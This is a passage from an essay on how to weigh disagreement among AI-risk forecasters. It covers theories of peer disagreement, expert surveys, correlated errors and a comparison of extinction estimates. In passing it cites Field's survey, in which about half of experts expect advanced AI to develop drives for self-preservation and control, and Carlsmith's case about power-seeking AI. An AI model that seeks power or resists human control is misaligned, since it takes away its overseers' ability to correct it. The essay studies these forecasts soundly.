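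Under the equal weight view, the combined forecast still depends on how the estimates are averaged. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%.

It is also unclear whether the two sides are peers. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't have to give Beth's view equal weight. The AI dispute also involves related questions, and someone who expects AGI by 2030 will think that a person who expects it in 2100 has already got one of them wrong. Elga's view therefore doesn't require people to give up every controversial opinion,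 but it also lets both camps in the AI debate ignore each other.

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the stricter condition that you must judge the other person's credentials independently of your own reasoning about the disputed question. Under this condition, a worried forecaster couldn't trust a superforecaster's judgment less for doubting that AI will kill everyone, but could do so for wrongly predicting AI's results on mathematics tests.

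### Modesty as a general policy

Gregory Lewis, who advised giving the AI 2027 model very little weight, defends a much broader kind of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He recommends finding the group most likely to know the answer and believing whatever it agrees on, while giving very little weight to your own impression of the arguments. If the group doesn't agree, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

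Lewis asks anyone who wants to overrule the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have a poor record isn't enough, because yours may be no better, and neither is showing that they are biased if you could easily have the same bias. Many people have pointed out that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but far fewer have published forecasts of their own that did better.

Lewis suggests that someone with an argument the experts haven't considered should publish it and see how many of them change their minds. Carlsmith's argument did badly on this test with the superforecasters, whose median probability for its conclusion ended at 1%.

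Lewis accepts that some contrarians do better than chance. He compares them to venture capitalists, who have a few big successes but lose most of their bets. Such a person's dissent should make you less confident in the majority without making you switch sides.

Modesty can lead people to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam gives some event 80% and Beatrice gives it 40%, and Beatrice modestly moves to 60%, halfway between them. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages all three figures and gets 60%. Their original views average only 53%. Charlie's result is higher because Beatrice's revised figure already included half of Adam's. Lewis proposes that people keep two numbers, one for how the evidence looks to them and another that allows for what everyone else thinks, and publish the first.

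Few AI forecasters say whether their estimates already take other people's views into account. Carlsmith had already allowed for the many thoughtful people who would give lower figures when he arrived at 5%, so averaging his estimate with theirs counts some of their doubt twice.

Modesty is also hard to apply to itself. Lewis concedes that only a minority of philosophers share so strong a view, so a modest person should apparently abandon it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, exempts disagreements about disagreement itself, and Lewis reluctantly does much the same. Christensen joked to 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in his theory than the theory allowed. The exception is untidy, but a rule can be useful for judging AI forecasts even if nobody can apply it to itself.

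### Evidence that counts for more than a vote

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) rejects the equal weight view. He thinks other people's opinions are evidence, but so are the facts and arguments behind them, and a reasonable person considers both.

Suppose the facts support a 10% chance of some event, but two careless forecasters each say 60%. They compare answers, average them, and stay at 60%. If only opinions count, agreeing has made their forecast reasonable, even though neither has looked at the facts more carefully. Kelly rightly objects to this consequence.

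The AI 2027 timeline model had a mistake of the kind he has in mind. When titotal ran part of it backwards, it implied that AI had been slowing research down in 2022. Anyone could repeat the calculation, so it would have been silly to weigh titotal's criticism against the number of people who admired the model.

People who have misread the evidence feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly. Kelly's view allows whoever is right to stand firm, but it doesn't help them find out whether they are right. It is therefore most useful for disputes about code or arithmetic, where a check can settle the matter. It helps much less with whether a superintelligence would want to kill people, because each side thinks it has weighed the arguments properly.

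### Predicting where experts will fail

Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* that outsiders can sometimes predict where experts will go wrong by looking at the experts' incentives. Anyone who spots a badly mispriced share can make money from it, so amateurs shouldn't expect to find many. But nobody at the Bank of Japan stood to get rich by correcting its monetary policy. Yudkowsky agreed with critics who thought the policy was too tight, and he believes Japan's later economic performance showed they were right.

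His argument applies well to AI surveys. Researchers win jobs and promotions for their results, but nobody will ever reward them for an accurate estimate of human extinction. So there's no reason to think competition has corrected the 10% median the way it corrects share prices.

But this is only a reason to doubt the majority, not to support the dissenter, because nothing corrects the dissenter's forecast either. To beat the experts regularly, Yudkowsky also needs to be good at telling which expert opinions are wrong. The Japanese example is weak evidence of that because he took the argument from recognised economists. He was choosing between experts, which is easier than overruling all of them.

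### Acting before there is a field

If Karnofsky was right in 2021 that forecasting advanced AI had no field of experts, there was no expert majority to overrule. He doubted that the subject even suited a university department. It seemed to him more like predicting who will win an election than like political science, which studies how elections work.

Karnofsky also agreed with sceptics that the people discussing the subject were few, alike and insular. He could see why it might look like clever people telling themselves a story about their own place in history. But he gave three reasons for not waiting until a large field had reached a consensus:

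- There might not be time, as with a pandemic in its first weeks.
- Critics are more likely to find the flaw in an idea once it is well known, and an idea that everybody ignores can't become accepted even if it is true.
- Someone who always waits for a consensus will almost never be among the first to notice and act on a hugely important problem.

These are good reasons to investigate the idea and prepare for it, but not to believe Karnofsky's forecast of a two in three chance of transformative AI this century. If no experts exist, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer, including Karnofsky's. Lewis, who has worked on questions that almost nobody else had studied, suggests imagining that many reasonable people had looked at the same problem and asking whether they would agree with you.

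Low confidence can still justify action. If 30% of experts thought your plane would explode and 70% thought it wouldn't, 80,000 Hours points out, you shouldn't shrug and board because they had no consensus. (The example makes caution look cheap, since a passenger can take another flight.)

Karnofsky's premise is also less true now than it was in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel on AI, and several groups publish timeline models and grade their own predictions. These efforts are the beginning of a field, but nobody in it has a track record on the long-run questions yet.

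### Five kinds of evidence for a layperson

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how someone who can't judge a subject might still choose between experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson may be unable to tell whether an argument about AI goals is sound, but can see who answers objections and who avoids them. AI 2027 paid two of its critics and published corrections, and Narayanan and Kapoor admitted several mistakes after the break-in at Hugging Face. Both deserve credit for this. But a quick, confident debater can seem to win without being right, so it is better to look for changed forecasts than clever replies.

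Few surveyed researchers are nearly certain of disaster, but about half put the chance at 10% or more. The majority therefore disagrees both with forecasters who treat disaster as nearly certain and with those who dismiss the risk. This disagreement deserves more weight if the researchers formed their opinions independently.

People qualified to judge what AI will do to the world by 2100 are hard to find, and nobody issues a credential for forecasting it. Hinton's Nobel Prize recognises his work on neural networks, not skill at forecasting. Good Judgment awards the title of superforecaster for measured accuracy, but only on short-range questions.

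Interests and biases affect both sides, and need a closer look than a layperson usually gives them.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of the five. Someone who can't follow astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. AI researchers' track record is poor in places. In 2022 they expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Track records can't settle the main question, because no one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

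### Who chooses to study AI risk, and who chooses to build AI

People who spend months studying AI risk were often worried before they began. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people hear the basic arguments and 100 of them become worried. If 20% of the worried people then study the subject full-time, but only 1% of the others do, the specialists will be 20 worried people and nine unworried ones. About 69% of the specialists will be worried, compared with 10% of the original group, even though studying the subject changed nobody's mind.

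The same thing can happen in reverse among people who build AI. If 10% of 100 worried people and 40% of 900 unworried people take jobs in AI, the industry gets ten worried people and 360 unworried ones. Fewer than 3% of its staff are then worried, even though, again, nobody has learned anything new.

AI researchers also have careers and money in the field, which gives them a reason to think their work is safe. Company leaders have a reason to predict powerful AI soon, because it helps them raise funds. 80,000 Hours doesn't dismiss these leaders' forecasts, since they see new systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. People who work on AI safety have an incentive too, because they depend on donors who think the danger is real.

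A fair reader should use these facts to discount both groups or neither, though it is tempting to use them only against the other side. A review in The Philosopher describes the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's warning that your tendency to see bias in others may come from your habit of overlooking your own.

A better approach would be to record people's opinions before and after they study the arguments. The 2023 debate came closest, and its sceptics were hardly more worried after weeks of study. But the organisers had picked them for their low forecasts, and people with no prior opinion might react differently.

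### How many AI experts know the arguments

Dissenters often complain that the majority has never considered their case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking AI experts how well they knew terms from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part.

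| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Logistic regression (machine learning) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (machine learning) | 41% |
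| Empirical risk minimisation (machine learning) | 43% |

Instrumental convergence, the idea that money and influence are useful for nearly any goal, is central to Carlsmith's argument. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% or so knew a little about it. Even so, most of these experts couldn't have explained one of the main reasons for fearing advanced AI, at least under that name.

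The experts may have known the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. More than 40% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, so not recognising a technical term can't be a very serious failing.

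Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The people who knew least about safety were the least worried, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring that gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were worried already. There were only about ten, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the research.

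He also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. The participants' opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for months of study, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts would be alarmed if someone explained the argument to them.

About 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so the participants do not form separate groups of worriers and sceptics.

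Field's survey, like others of this kind, probably attracted people already interested in AI safety, so experts' familiarity with the subject may be lower than his results suggest. A dissenter can fairly use his results to argue that many experts haven't studied the case for worry, but the results don't show that those experts would accept it if they did.

### Why 1,489 answers can count as five

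Elga thinks that if 99 peers independently assess a question and disagree with you, their view should far outweigh yours. That is clearly right for arithmetic. When people make mistakes independently, the mistakes tend to cancel out, so a large group is very reliable.

AI researchers don't make entirely separate mistakes. They read the same papers, learned the same methods and answered the same survey question, whose wording can push everybody in one direction. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent opinions:

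n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. For 1,489 answers, roughly the size of AI Impacts' latest sample, and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the formula gives:

1,489 / (1 + 1,488 × 0.2) = 1,489 / 298.6 ≈ 5

| Correlation between errors | 99 answers are worth | 1,489 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1,489 |
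| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people answer, their answers can never be worth more than 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. When r is 0.2, that limit is five, so going from 99 answers to 1,489 adds almost nothing. The 0.2 is an assumption. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing how far each person's answer was from the right one.

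It would help more to ask a different kind of expert. Suppose a second group of 1,489 people also has a correlation of 0.2 among its members, but only 0.05 with the first group. Averaging the two groups would then be about as informative as averaging eight independent opinions. This is a good reason to look at superforecasters and economists as well as AI researchers, even if each group has obvious weaknesses.

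The formula reduces the weight of dissenters too. Ten safety researchers who read the same essays and talk to one another every week might have a correlation of 0.6, in which case they count as fewer than two independent forecasters.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how far a dissenter should move towards the majority. If the dissenter says 50% and the majority says 10%, and the majority counts as five opinions and the dissenter as one, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 14%. If the dissenter's work deserves to count as three opinions, the result is about 20%. If the majority counted as 1,489 fully independent opinions, the result would be 10% in both cases. So a dissenter who has done unusually careful work can reasonably stay well above the majority, though still far below their original 50%, but they need evidence from outside the dispute that their work is that good.

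### Three numbers side by side

People often quote the researchers' 10%, Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% together, as if they were answers to one question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that such estimates have no standard method and that "doom" can mean anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Here is what each number measures:

| | AI Impacts survey | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
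|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Event | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, including permanent loss of human power | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Deadline | None | 2070 | 2100 |
| Condition | None | None | None |
| Date | December 2024 | 2021 | June to October 2022 |
| Respondents | Published AI researchers | One researcher | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament |
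| Effort | One question in a survey of about 15 minutes | A full report | Up to four months, spread over 59 questions |
| Averaging | Median | Product of his six probabilities | Median |

No adjustment is needed for the condition, because all three estimates already allow for the chance that dangerous AI never arrives. The two groups' figures are both medians, so they match on that as well. (The researchers' mean was 18.3%, and it would be unfair to set that beside the superforecasters' median.)

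The deadline is fairly easy to adjust. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 would become about 8% by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed constant, or if APS systems were certain to arrive by 2100 and his other five probabilities stayed the same. The version of the researchers' question with a hundred-year limit would be the best match.

The comparison depends on when the estimates were made. In the table, the researchers are twice as worried as Carlsmith. But by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, and the researchers' median was still 5% in 2023, so he is at least twice as worried as they are when the estimates are closer in date.

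The events are harder to compare because extinction is narrower than a permanent loss of power, so the superforecasters' 0.38% should be too low for a fair comparison with Carlsmith. Another panel of superforecasters avoided this problem by answering Carlsmith's question, and gave 0.3% in September 2022 and 1% by May 2023. The 0.3% is lower than the 0.38% for extinction alone, even though it covers a broader event. The panels had different members and Carlsmith's question had an earlier deadline, so it is impossible to tell how much the wording mattered.

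The closest available matches are more than 10% for Carlsmith, 5% for the researchers and 1% for the superforecasters. His odds are then at least 11 times the superforecasters', compared with about 14 times in the original figures. The adjustment reverses the order of Carlsmith and the researchers but closes little of the gap between him and the superforecasters, so most of that gap is probably real disagreement.

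We have no sound way to adjust for who the respondents were or how much effort they made, because we don't know what the researchers would say after studying the question for months, or what Carlsmith would have said if he had started out as a sceptic. Asking all three the same question in the same month would remove the other differences. Measuring the effect of the extra effort would require paying randomly chosen researchers to study the question for months.
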